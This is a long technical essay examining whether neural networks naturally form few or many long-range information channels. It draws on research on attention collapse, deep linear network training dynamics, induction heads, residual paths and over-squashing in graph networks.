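Earlier theories of untrained transformers either assumed perfectly even attention or used approximations that fail when the initial queries and keys are large. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) adapted a physics model of disordered materials to get an exact treatment for very long sequences. They found a sharp threshold in the size of the initial query and key weights. For 1,024 unrelated tokens, this threshold corresponds to attention scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7.

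Below the threshold, a head spreads its attention over all tokens and pushes the positions towards rank collapse. Above it, the head attends to only a few tokens, which keeps the positions distinct. But these links are random, regardless of what the tokens mean, and hard to change through training, so they aren't a ready-made set of long channels. Giorlandino and Goldt call this state entropy collapse, and skip connections can't fix it. In real, finite sequences, the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold.

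A trainable transformer therefore needs small initial query and key weights to avoid fixed random attention, and strong enough skip connections to avoid rank collapse. The required strength depends on the number of layers. To test this, Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer versions of BERT, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other, on simple children's stories. They used two starting points in each regime, and the models that started with either fixed random attention or rank collapse failed to learn.

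Applying layer normalisation before each block, as GPT-2 does, also delays rank collapse to a much greater depth than applying it afterwards. In models such as GPT-2, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the full sequence doesn't collapse, because early positions have few positions to average over. Late positions in a long text can still become alike, and the theory describes these positions only approximately.

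One experiment removes the shared signal by subtracting the average value across the sequence from attention's output. In theory, this prevents rank collapse. In preliminary tests, 30-layer models with this change learned from starting points where ordinary attention failed. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) also treats avoiding rank collapse at the start as a precondition for deep stacks of attention to learn meaningful features. Its analysis covers only the forward pass, and none of this work describes which channels training will build.

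The result is mixed for Wentworth's premise. Attention in a randomly initialized network that can be trained connects distant positions, but weakly and without selecting particular tokens. Training still has to create a head that reliably retrieves one relevant token from far away.

### Measurements on an untrained GPT-2

MadHatter suspected that transformers start out crowded with information channels, and tried to test this. MadHatter reasoned that an untrained transformer's many small weights throw "random pseudo-information all over the place", so nudging any position should slightly affect everything downstream. MadHatter also cited the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains a smaller network close to a good solution, which training mostly uncovers by removing the rest. Wentworth replied that such a "ticket" is a working subcircuit, which is very different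 from an information channel.

MadHatter first estimated the mutual information between the residual streams of a randomly initialised model the size of GPT-2 small and those of the trained GPT-2, which served as a stand-in for knowledge of the environment. The estimate, which assumed that both models' activations were normally distributed, fell from 142.3 at the first layer to 97.7 after the last.

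MadHatter thought these numbers seemed high and couldn't tell whether they were real or came from error in estimating the correlations. The estimate kept falling as the sample grew, though it seemed to level off above zero. The doubt was reasonable, because chance correlations alone would produce an average estimate of more than 40 bits for two unrelated sets of 768 numbers with 10,000 samples. Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of long channels. If both models process the same text, their streams at a given position both contain information about the current token, so they would share information even if none passed between positions.

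Wentworth proposed a more direct test, which uses a matrix that records how much a small change in each upstream value alters each downstream value. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it transmits along each independent direction. He expected the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the network's values vary together, to show much the same pattern. One or three large values would fit the scarce-channels picture, in which a few main channels affect almost everything and the parts are otherwise nearly independent. A slow decline, in a matrix that doesn't split into separate blocks, would mean many medium-sized channels that overlap, as in the crowded house.

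The same amount of shared variance can come from one channel or several. Suppose 100 values each have a variance of 1, and half of that variance is shared. If all the shared variance comes from one common signal, the covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 of 0.5. If it comes from ten signals, mixed in different proportions in each value, the matrix has ten large eigenvalues that average 5.5.

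MadHatter reported that the covariance of the residual stream had a few large eigenvalues, but disputed what this meant, suggesting that every channel might be open and that they might all just point in similar average directions. Wentworth answered that channels with highly correlated contents carry approximately the same information, so they amount to one channel. This is a fair way to count information, but covariance has another weakness as a test, because two parts of a network can vary together without communicating if they both depend on the same input.

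Measuring the effect of small changes avoids that problem. MadHatter computed the matrix of these effects, called the Jacobian, from the first residual stream to the last. One calculation used a single token near the end of a 1,024-token text, and the other two tokens two positions apart. Many singular values were close to zero, but many others were not much smaller than the largest. MadHatter had expected almost every direction to get through.

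The single-token result is weak evidence, because a skip connection by itself transmits every direction equally. The two-token result is stronger evidence, because only attention could have carried the effect between the tokens. Attention seems to have used many directions at once, which doesn't fit a network with one or three main channels. However, two positions is a very short distance, and MadHatter noted that a proper answer would require the same calculation over many tokens. If the pattern held over long distances, an untrained transformer would already have many faint links between distant positions, and training would strengthen a few of them and make the information they carry useful.

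## How does training build a channel through many parts?

An untrained transformer connects distant positions only weakly, so training has to build any strong and specific channel. Wentworth's second premise is that the pressure needed to build a channel grows with the number of parts it passes through. Whether training time grows the same way depends on whether improving one part at a time lowers the loss. We can check this most simply in a network that is a row of single weights.

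### A chain of weights

Suppose a signal passes through L weights in a row, each of which multiplies it by its own value. The output is the input times P, the product of all the weights. We want the output to equal the input, so training minimises ½(1 − P)². Gradient descent then changes each weight at the rate

(1 − P) × (the product of the other L − 1 weights).

The bracketed term is the remaining error, and the product measures how much of the signal gets through the rest of the chain. If almost nothing gets through, adjusting one weight hardly changes the output, so that weight receives almost no gradient, however large the error is.

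If all the weights start at the same value w₀, they stay equal, and

dw/dt = (1 − w^L) w^(L−1),

where t is the number of training steps times the step size. While w is small, the bracket is close to 1, so w grows at a rate of about w^(L−1). For L above 2, solving this equation gives the approximate time before the chain starts to work:

T ≈ w₀^−(L−2) / (L − 2).

With w₀ = 0.1, the wait is 10 for a chain of 3 weights, about 333 for 5 weights, and about 12.5 million for 10 weights. At a step size of 0.01, the wait for the 10-weight chain is about 1.25 billion steps.

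In the chain of ten, training spends more than 99% of its time raising the weights from their starting value of 0.1 to 0.2. When the weights reach 0.5, their product is still only about 0.001, but training needs only about 32 more units of time to finish. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a very long time and then drops suddenly.

The logarithm of the waiting time is

log₂ T ≈ (L − 2) log₂(1/w₀) − log₂(L − 2),

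which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain. With w₀ = 0.1, each extra weight adds about 3.3 bits, less a small correction. Wentworth's "bits of optimization" per part can therefore be read as a statement about training time as well as rarity. Following the slope of the loss doesn't help much here, because progress in one weight has almost no effect on the loss while the others are small.

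### What sets the cost per part

The extra training time per part approaches zero as w₀ approaches 1. A chain of ten weights that all start at 0.9 has no plateau, and its product passes 0.9 after about 0.4 units of time. The second premise therefore depends on the first, because long channels take exponentially long to build if each untrained part weakens the signal, but not if the untrained network already passes it on.

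Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same equation for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. If the starting matrices line up in a particular way, the network separates into independent chains, each connecting one input pattern to the output pattern it predicts.

They then asked what happens when the starting strength of the whole chain stays fixed as it gets longer. The formula above gives these approximate waiting times:

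| Weights in the chain | Every weight starts at 0.1 | The product starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 333 | 21 |
| 10 | 12.5 million | 31 |
| 100 | 10⁹⁶ | 9 |

For the product of the weights to start at 0.001, each weight has to start at about 0.5 in a chain of 10 and 0.93 in a chain of 100. Longer chains also need smaller training steps to remain stable, so the number of steps levels off with depth instead of falling. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by training linear networks of 3 to 100 layers to classify MNIST handwritten digits.

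Ordinary random weights don't line up like this. Learning times grew with depth when the researchers drew the weights from a normal distribution, scaled so that a typical signal kept its length. A deep stack of such matrices preserves the average length by greatly amplifying a few directions and shrinking almost all the others. With random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it, learning times didn't depend on depth.

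Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the chain of single weights also trains slowly from standard random starting points. A weight drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 has an average size of about 0.8, so the product of 50 such weights has an average size of about 0.00001. The number of training steps grows exponentially with depth, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with depth.

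Starting every weight near 1 doesn't help if the target is −1. All the weights then shrink together, and their product falls towards zero. Training stalls until one weight turns negative.

Wider layers often avoid this trap. A single number has to pass through zero to change sign, but a matrix can usually reach another matrix by going around the flat region. Shamir tested stacks of two to eight 25×25 matrices on a target chosen to be difficult, using three ways of setting the starting weights. The number of training steps grew exponentially with depth under two of these methods but not under the third, which scattered the matrices more widely around the identity matrix. With other targets, exponential slowdowns weren't particularly common. The slowdown that Wentworth describes therefore occurs in a one-dimensional chain that starts weak, but depth doesn't always cause it.

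The same dynamics give some support to the third premise, that training keeps channels small. If two chains start equally weak, but one carries a pattern that predicts the output half as strongly as the other's, the weaker pattern's plateau lasts about twice as long. If training stops after the stronger pattern's plateau ends but before the weaker one's does, only the stronger pattern has a channel. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which uses deep linear networks as a tractable model of depth, cites earlier evidence that depth favours low-rank maps, which transmit few independent directions.

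### How a writer and a reader adapt to each other

A writer and a reader that share a direction in the residual stream form a chain of two (L = 2). The waiting time is then ln(1/w₀), which is only 2.3 when w₀ = 0.1. The gradient on each one's direction points along the other's, so when a stronger connection would lower the loss, training turns the two towards each other and lengthens both, even if they don't overlap at the start. The process stalls only if both have zero length, because neither then produces a gradient on the other.

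Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, found a similarly short wait in a solvable model of attention. Its heads must pick out the one token in a sequence that contains a signal, while the other tokens contain only noise. All the heads first align with the average signal. They stay alike for a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of dimensions, and then different heads align with different variations of the signal.

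A head's chance alignment with a direction starts at around 1/√D in D dimensions, or about 0.01 when D = 10,000, and then grows exponentially. The wait before the heads begin to differ therefore grows with the logarithm of D, so squaring the number of dimensions would only double it. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to differ after about 10 units of time, although the exact moment depended on the random starting weights.

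Training can therefore build a direct channel between two components fairly easily in a transformer, even across many layers, because skip connections change each intermediate factor from w to 1 + w, which starts near 1. Training is harder when a channel is useful only if several components perform different functions correctly. The writing component has to compute useful information, the reading component has to select it, and a later component has to use the result. Each component's gradient depends on the others, as with the weights in the chain. The effective length of the chain is then the number of components that have to work together, which may be much smaller than the number of layers between the channel's ends.

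### Induction heads

The best-studied case of this cooperation is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measures this ability with a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. A perfect induction head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, 49 positions back.

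The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At every position, the earlier head copies in the identity of the preceding token, so the position of "Lovelace" also holds the information "preceded by Ada". At the second "Ada", the later head uses the current token as its query, matches it to that information at "Lovelace", and copies "Lovelace" forward. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, calls this kind of link K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys.

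Copying requires both heads, because the previous-token head supplies the record in the induction head's keys, and the induction head matches against that record to copy. But training could build them one at a time, since knowing the previous token often helps to predict the next one even without copying. Training could build the previous-token head for that purpose first, and then build the induction head to use its record.

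Researchers first studied how these heads form in very small models. As Yin and Steinhardt recount, Olsson and colleagues (2022) trained attention-only transformers with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared as the models got better at using earlier text, measured by the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. Removing the heads made this measure worse.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed the change in larger models. They gave each model a string followed by the same string without its last token, and checked whether it could supply the missing token. In the last version saved before a model learned to do this, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. In the next saved version, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the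 model had to copy. The saved versions are mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so we can't tell from them which head formed first.

Induction heads may make other mechanisms easier to learn. Yin and Steinhardt also studied function vector heads, whose outputs represent a task the model has inferred from examples in its prompt. Across 12 language models, these heads mattered much more than induction heads for learning tasks from examples. Many began as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the opposite direction. The researchers speculate that induction heads, which are simpler, help training find the more complex function vector heads. If they are right, part of the chain already exists when training begins to build the second mechanism, so counting all its parts would overstate how hard it is to learn.

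Partial solutions can help in the same way. Adhikari trained tiny transformers on prompts that contain two names and then repeat one of them. The correct answer is the other name. With six possible names, a model without attention gives each a probability of about 17%. A model with one attention head gives each of the two names in the prompt about 50%, and a model with two heads in the same layer solves the task perfectly. These were separate models, not stages of one training run, but they show that half of the mechanism can already lower the loss.

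### The moment of emergence

If several heads have to learn the right pattern together, chance differences at the start of training could change when they learn it. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs per size, each with different random starting weights. For each task, they looked for the first saved copy that gave the correct next token the highest probability.

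The same ability appeared at widely different points in different runs. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the repetition task in 143,000 steps, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability that a model gave to the correct token also rose abruptly. This suggests that the jumps here didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers have argued produces such jumps by hiding gradual progress.

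To find out what a model lacked just before the jump, the researchers took attention patterns from the first saved copy that succeeded and inserted them into the copy saved before it. They tested one head at a time, picked the 16 that made the most difference, and then replaced the patterns of several of these at once. This recovered most of the missing performance, although the rest of the model came from before the jump. The model could therefore already process the information and mainly lacked the right routes between positions. The test doesn't show how long the other parts took to form, because they came from shortly before the jump.

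The ability to copy emerged at different steps for different examples of the task, so the evidence doesn't show that one channel switches on for the whole task. In the 410-million-parameter models, the heads that mattered for all the examples made up, on average, 23% of those that mattered for any of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one run the figure was only 7%.

### What makes a pattern hard to find

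Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In one task, a sequence starts with 16 random bits. Each of the next 16 bits records whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd. The positions are the same in every sequence, and a one-layer transformer has to discover them. Knowing any two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so finding two of the positions brings no benefit until the model also finds the third.

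The loss fell in jumps, each occurring when the model learned the rule for one output bit. In the case examined closely, two heads narrowed their attention at the same moment. Runs with different starting weights learned the rules in different orders.

The difficulty depended on how many bits the model could choose from and how many it needed. With 8 starting bits, the model could learn any number of positions. With 16, it struggled when it had to find about half of them. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the positions within 10,000 steps, unless each rule used one position or all 32. These results fit the number of possible choices. There are 70 ways to choose 4 positions from 8, about 13,000 to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 from 32. Specifying one of these choices takes about 6, 14 and 29 bits of information, respectively.

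Bushnaq objects that a transformer can bring any two inputs together by changing two parameters. Attention does make the route short, but the model still has to learn which positions to connect. With 16 starting bits and 8 positions to find, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention scores towards the correct positions, it solved the task in under 1,000 steps.

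A second task was designed to separate these effects from the complexity of the rule. A row of cells changes over time, and each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With nudged attention, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps whatever the length of the row. Changing the number of possible rules or colours barely affected the plateau.

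A longer row increases both the distance to the relevant cells and the number of cells to search, so we can't tell from this result alone which matters. Adding more rows to the sequence increases the number of cells without changing the distance, and it also lengthened the plateau once the model had enough rows to infer the rule. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from the number of cells to search. The researchers also kept the number of tokens per training step constant, so longer sequences meant fewer examples at each step.

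More heads made learning faster on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately and only a few need to succeed. On the bit task, 128 heads could learn the pattern even when each carried a single number. Adding layers made that task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. Training first on artificial data tended to make some abilities appear earlier in language models, but this comparison used only four starting points. All the language models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters. The artificial tasks used fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content, which may be easier or harder.

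### Competition between heads and pathways

A network usually has several components that could carry the same information. In Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, the next token in a sequence depends on three groups of four earlier tokens, and some groups matter more than others. In a one-layer transformer with three heads, all three heads first learned to attend to the most important group, even though each could have learned a different group from the start. One head then moved to the next group while the others compensated, and eventually each head covered a different group.

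In the standard version of the task, the more important groups were also nearer, but the heads competed and specialised in the same way when the researchers reversed the ordering. So the strength of the dependence seems to matter more than its distance. Smaller training sets produced fewer stages. With 600 examples, the model gave very little weight to the least important group.

This process required chance differences between the heads. When all the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads received identical gradients and stayed identical, so the model learned only one pattern. Small random starting weights let the heads diverge, and larger ones made them diverge sooner.

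*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyzes the same kind of competition between whole stacks of layers. The networks send the input through two or more separate pathways and add the results. If the pathways are infinitely wide, random differences average out, and the pathways share every feature of the data evenly. At any finite width, one pathway starts slightly ahead. Its layers pass on more of the signal, so they receive larger gradients, and its lead grows until the pathways together have removed the error.

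A small initial lead grows more in deeper chains. Suppose two chains, each made of equal weights, have products that start at 0.010 and 0.011 and must add up to 1 by the end of training. With two weights in each chain, the final contributions are about 48% and 52%, so the original 10% lead stays the same. With three weights, they are 41% and 59%, with ten they are 17% and 83%, and in the limit of very long chains they are 10% and 90%.

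Shi and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer. When two pathways had two layers of weights each, they divided the features roughly evenly. With seven layers, each of the strongest features sat mainly in one pathway, and which pathway varied with the random starting weights. The trend also appeared in networks with ReLU or tanh activations.

This competition helps to explain why long channels can remain scarce even when many routes are possible. The first route to succeed removes the error, and with it the gradient that would have built the others. Competition also limits what an interpreter can infer from a channel's location. Although the data determine which features are worth carrying, which of several equivalent routes carries them can be a matter of chance. For example, in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier split across two processors, one half learned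 largely about colour and the other largely about texture.

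## How does a network's wiring affect which distant parts become connected?

The wiring a designer chooses determines which routes exist in a network and how many parts each one passes through. When several routes are equivalent, chance can determine which one carries a feature. Wentworth's argument is about long routes, and Lucius Bushnaq, in a comment on his post, doubted that most networks have many of them.

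In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer has a weight for every input, so training can connect any two pixels of a photograph by changing two weights of one neuron, however far apart the pixels are. Bushnaq therefore regards the whole input as a single point of contact with the environment, and the output as the only other one. If he is right, few of these interface points are far apart inside a network, and Wentworth's proposed match between long channels and long-range dependence would explain little of what happens there. Bushnaq says the same of transformers, and the only prominent exception he could think of was convolutional networks.

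For a transformer, the figure of two parameters is approximate, because a head uses the same weights at every position and has none specific to the pair of tokens 5 and 105. Training still has to find the right pairs of tokens, but the tokens in between don't have to relay anything.

The number of bits needed to specify a connection grows much faster with distance in a convolutional network than in a transformer. In a transformer, picking one of 1,024 tokens takes 10 bits, and doubling the length of the text adds 1 more. In a network of 3×3 convolutions, a message that travels 100 pixels needs 100 layers. If each layer takes 3 bits to get right, the route takes 300 bits, and doubling the distance adds another 300. Bushnaq's objection to the claim that distance across the input requires many more bits is therefore strong for transformers but weak for convolutions.

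Almost every deep network still has one long route, from input to output through all the layers. Skip connections shorten this route too.

### Skip connections open the route in advance

A plain chain multiplies a signal by each of its weights in turn. With skip connections, each factor w becomes 1 + w, because the signal also passes the layer unchanged. If a writer adds a signal with strength a, and a reader n blocks later picks it up with strength r, the strength of the whole connection is

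r × (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂) … (1 + wₙ) × a.

The weights in the middle can all start near zero without blocking the signal, so training only has to learn the two ends, a and r. Suppose there are 50 middle weights, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Together they typically multiply the signal by about 0.8, and in two thirds of such chains by between about 0.4 and 1.6. In a plain chain, 50 weights of size 0.1 would shrink the signal by a factor of 10⁵⁰.

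This reverses the default along the depth of the network. The route now stays open unless some block learns w = −1, so the network resembles Wentworth's crowded house. Channels can still be scarce even though the information is present everywhere downstream, because each reader responds only to certain directions.

Multiplying out the brackets shows which routes the signal takes. For three blocks,

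(1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)(1 + w₃) = 1 + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ + w₁w₂w₃.

Each of the eight terms is a path that goes through some blocks and skips the others. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and the number that go through exactly k blocks is the number of ways to choose k from n.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit, Wilber and Belongie used this expansion in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) to study a 110-layer image classifier with 54 blocks. The classifier has about 18 quadrillion paths, and more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks. The blocks in a real network are nonlinear, so the paths don't simply add up as in the formula, but the number of paths is the same.

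To find out which paths matter for training, the researchers ran images forward through the whole trained network and sent the gradient back along one path at a time, through the layers of k randomly chosen blocks and the skip connections of all the others. They took 1,000 measurements for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. To get the total contribution of each path length, they multiplied the average gradient size at that length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of the paths.

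The simple formula reproduces this pattern if every w is about 0.26. The paths through k blocks then together contribute 0.26ᵏ times their number. Weighted by contribution, the average path length is 11 blocks, and about 95% of the total comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. Longer paths are more numerous, but each is so weak that together they add little to the total.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network using a random selection of 23 blocks at each step, which made the typical path about 11.5 blocks long. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training can therefore succeed without the very long paths. The network may still need more than 23 blocks in total, because different steps used different blocks.

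Removing parts of a trained network gave similar results. Deleting any one layer from VGG, a plain network with 15 layers in this experiment, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, although deleting a block that shrinks the image had somewhat more effect. With 10 of its 54 blocks deleted, the residual network's error rate was about 20%. Deleting 10 blocks breaks long paths far more often than short ones. About 34% of the paths through 5 blocks remain intact, compared with 1.5% of those through 17 blocks and 0.04% of those through 27.

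These measurements add up the sizes of the gradients but ignore their directions, so contributions that look large could partly cancel. But another experiment also suggests that depth matters less than the number of layers implies. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error rate of 6.42% on the same images. Two 110-layer residual networks with about as many parameters had error rates of 6.61% and 6.37%.

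*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists the path view alongside two other explanations of why skip connections help. The older one is that they make it easy for a layer to copy its input, and the other is that very deep networks approximate a smooth process in time. A signal may cross 54 blocks but be processed by only about 11 of them, which is compatible with all three explanations. The number of layers therefore overstates how many parts have to work together.

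### Graph networks, where distance is real

A graph neural network takes in a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. At each layer, every node receives messages from its direct neighbours and updates its own list of numbers, so information needs at least r layers to reach a node r edges away. A skip connection doesn't reduce that number, because it only preserves what a node already holds.

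Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, noticed that the number of nodes that can send information to a given node can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the list of numbers that stores this information stays the same length. They called the resulting loss of information over-squashing. To measure it, they built binary trees in which every edge points towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and some marked neighbours. The root also has marked neighbours, and the network has to output the letter of the leaf that has the same number of them. The pairing of letters and numbers changes with every example, so the root needs information from all the leaves.

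All four types of network that Alon and Yahav tested could fit trees of depth 3, which have 8 leaves. At depth 4, one standard type, the graph convolutional network, reached only 70% accuracy on its training data. At depth 5, none of the four fitted the data perfectly, even after tens of thousands of passes through the examples. The two types that did better on deeper trees can weight incoming messages by what the receiving node already holds. Alon and Yahav suggest that this lets the root ignore the branch without the answer, so its final list of numbers has to hold information from only half the leaves.

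A network can struggle to deliver a message over only five edges if too many other messages arrive with it. Alon and Yahav suspect that networks that do well on public datasets with long-range dependence have often learned short-range clues instead. If so, the wiring affects which facts about the environment the network learns to use, as well as limiting which channels form.

### How fast the influence falls

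Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, measured over-squashing with the Jacobian, the same tool that MadHatter applied to GPT-2. They asked how much node i's number changes when the input at node s, r edges away, changes slightly. After r layers, the answer is at most

(αβ)ʳ × (Âʳ)ᵢₛ.

Here α and β are the steepest slopes of the functions that update nodes and compute messages, respectively. The matrix Â describes the wiring, and its entry for two neighbours i and j is 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours each has. Its rth power adds up the contributions of all r-step routes.

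Consider two nodes 10 steps apart in the middle of a long line. Every node on the line has two neighbours, so each step contributes a factor of 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3. Only one 10-step route connects the two nodes. If αβ is 1, the influence of one on the other is therefore at most

(1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000017.

If a direct link is added between the two nodes and no weights change, each node has three neighbours, so the influence after one step is at most 1/√(4 × 4) = 1/4. This limit is about 15,000 times as large as the one without the link.

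Adding layers helps only to a limited extent, because the signal can move back and forth along the line. Its influence therefore spreads in a bell curve, as it does between pixels in a stack of convolutions. For our two nodes, the limit rises to about 0.024 after some 150 layers, then falls as the signal keeps spreading.

Larger weights can raise the limit, but they raise it for every node. If αβ is 3, the factor of 3¹⁰ cancels the loss along the 10-step route, so the limit becomes 1. But the limits for all the nodes that can influence the receiver now add up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the distant node's share is as small as before. Increasing the width, which is how many numbers each node holds, causes the same problem. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* by Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023) proves a similar bound for nodes that hold many numbers. It finds that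 wider nodes let a network pass labels over greater distances, but also make the whole network more sensitive and possibly worse on new data.

Di Giovanni and colleagues also proved that adding layers generally doesn't fix over-squashing. If the number of layers is close to the distance between two badly connected nodes, the nodes barely influence each other, and if it is much larger, vanishing gradients become the main problem. They concluded that the shape of the graph matters most, and that over-squashing happens between nodes with a high commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one node to the other and back.

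Commute time accounts for all the routes between two nodes, not just the shortest. On a line of 11 nodes, a random walk takes an average of 200 steps to go from one end to the other and back. Adding a link between the ends reduces this to 20. In a graph made of two dense clusters joined by a single bridge, commute times between nodes in different clusters are high, even if the nodes are only a few steps apart.

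### Crowding and distance are different costs

In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) object that "over-squashing" covers two problems. One is a topological bottleneck in the graph, such as the bridge between two clusters. The other is a computational bottleneck in the message-passing procedure, which they measure by the number of messages that feed into a node.

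Far corners of a large square grid influence each other very little, even though the grid has no bridge and therefore no topological bottleneck. This is because messages can reach a node along more than a million different 10-step walks, from an area of only 221 nodes. A node with thousands of direct neighbours is overloaded with messages after one layer, although none of them has travelled far. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) also describes cases of information loss at short range. In those cases, adding a virtual node that exchanges messages with the whole graph improved performance only modestly.

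The distinction between route length and crowding matters for Wentworth's argument, in which a channel's difficulty depends on the number of parts on its route. Adding links shortens routes but also brings more messages to each node, which can worsen crowding. Graph transformers are an extreme case. Di Giovanni and colleagues describe them as networks that link every pair of nodes and weight the links by attention. They have no long routes, but each node has to select the relevant information from everything that arrives.

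### Do networks benefit from the links?

Alon and Yahav tested whether missing links between nodes made existing networks less accurate. They took models that other researchers had carefully tuned and connected every node to every other in the last layer only, without adding weights. On a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, this reduced errors in predicting chemical properties by 42%. On two other collections, errors fell by 12% and 4.8%.

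Later results are less encouraging. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested graph networks on eleven standard datasets, with and without rewiring the graph, and found that rewiring didn't consistently help. They tried up to three rewiring methods on each dataset. On the citation network Cora, the best accuracy was 77.1% without rewiring and between 75.4% and 77.7% with it. On one protein dataset, the best rewired network raised accuracy from 66.5% to 72.9%, but on an enzyme dataset every rewiring method lowered it.

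Kormann and colleagues argue that in most of these tasks the relevant information lies within a few steps of each node. They also suspect that clusters with few links between them often have little useful information to exchange. If they are right, a link brings no benefit where the environment has no long-range dependence, as Wentworth's fourth premise predicts. But accuracy is an indirect test because it doesn't show whether a network used its new links, and the researchers call for measuring directly where the relevant information lies.

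### When training can choose its own long links

A layer that reads the residual stream gets the sum of all earlier outputs and can't select an individual one. Some newer designs learn weights for the links between layers. This makes it easier to see which long links training strengthens when they add almost no overhead.

In *DenseFormer* (2024), Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues added a step after each transformer block that takes a weighted combination of the block's output, every earlier block's output and the initial token vectors. The weight on the current block's output starts at 1 and the others start at 0, so the model begins as an ordinary transformer. Because each added link has only one weight to learn, its gradient doesn't depend on another weight being large first, and training can start using the link immediately if that lowers the loss.

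Training did open long-distance channels. The trained weights showed strong reuse of outputs from distant layers, and the pattern recurred at several depths and across different random starting weights. When equivalent pathways competed, by contrast, the winner depended on chance. Here, a link from layer 3 to layer 40 has no exact substitute, because no other link gives layer 40 direct access to layer 3's output.

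A DenseFormer with 48 blocks predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 72. Giving an ordinary transformer an adjustable strength for each of its normal skip connections made no significant difference, so the gain seems to come from direct access to particular earlier outputs. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that this access lets a model reuse early features without reserving room for them in every intervening layer.

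The experiment shows that a few long links are enough. The full 48-block design has 1,224 link weights, but a version with only 62 still matched the 72-block transformer. That version combines outputs only after every fifth block and uses only every fourth earlier output. The designers fixed the width of each link, with each weight multiplying the entire list of numbers at every token position, so the experiment can't show whether training would have kept the links narrow.

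### More room in the stream

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single residual stream with several parallel copies. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the copies and adds its output to each copy with a separate weight. Another set of weights mixes the copies. The model learns all of these weights during training, and in one version it also adjusts them for each token.

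The benefit of adjustable connections depended on the number of copies. An ordinary language model with a billion parameters had a loss of 2.811 on one set of test texts. With adjustable connections but only one copy, the loss was slightly worse, at 2.819. It fell to 2.802 with two copies and 2.781 with four, and eight copies brought almost no further gain. Freezing the weights that mix and read the copies raised the loss by 0.021.

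Both designs gained little from making the strength of an ordinary skip connection adjustable, but they improved when the model could keep information from different layers apart. Communication across depth in a transformer therefore seems to be limited by a lack of separate space in the residual stream. The stream already connects distant layers, but information sent through it has to remain distinguishable from everything else it carries.

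When mixing is unconstrained, small amplifications can compound across layers. If each layer's mixing step amplifies the streams by 5%, a hundred layers amplify them by a factor of about 130. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains how manifold-constrained hyper-connections avoid this. Their mixing matrices have no negative entries, and each row and column sums to one, so they can't amplify the streams overall.

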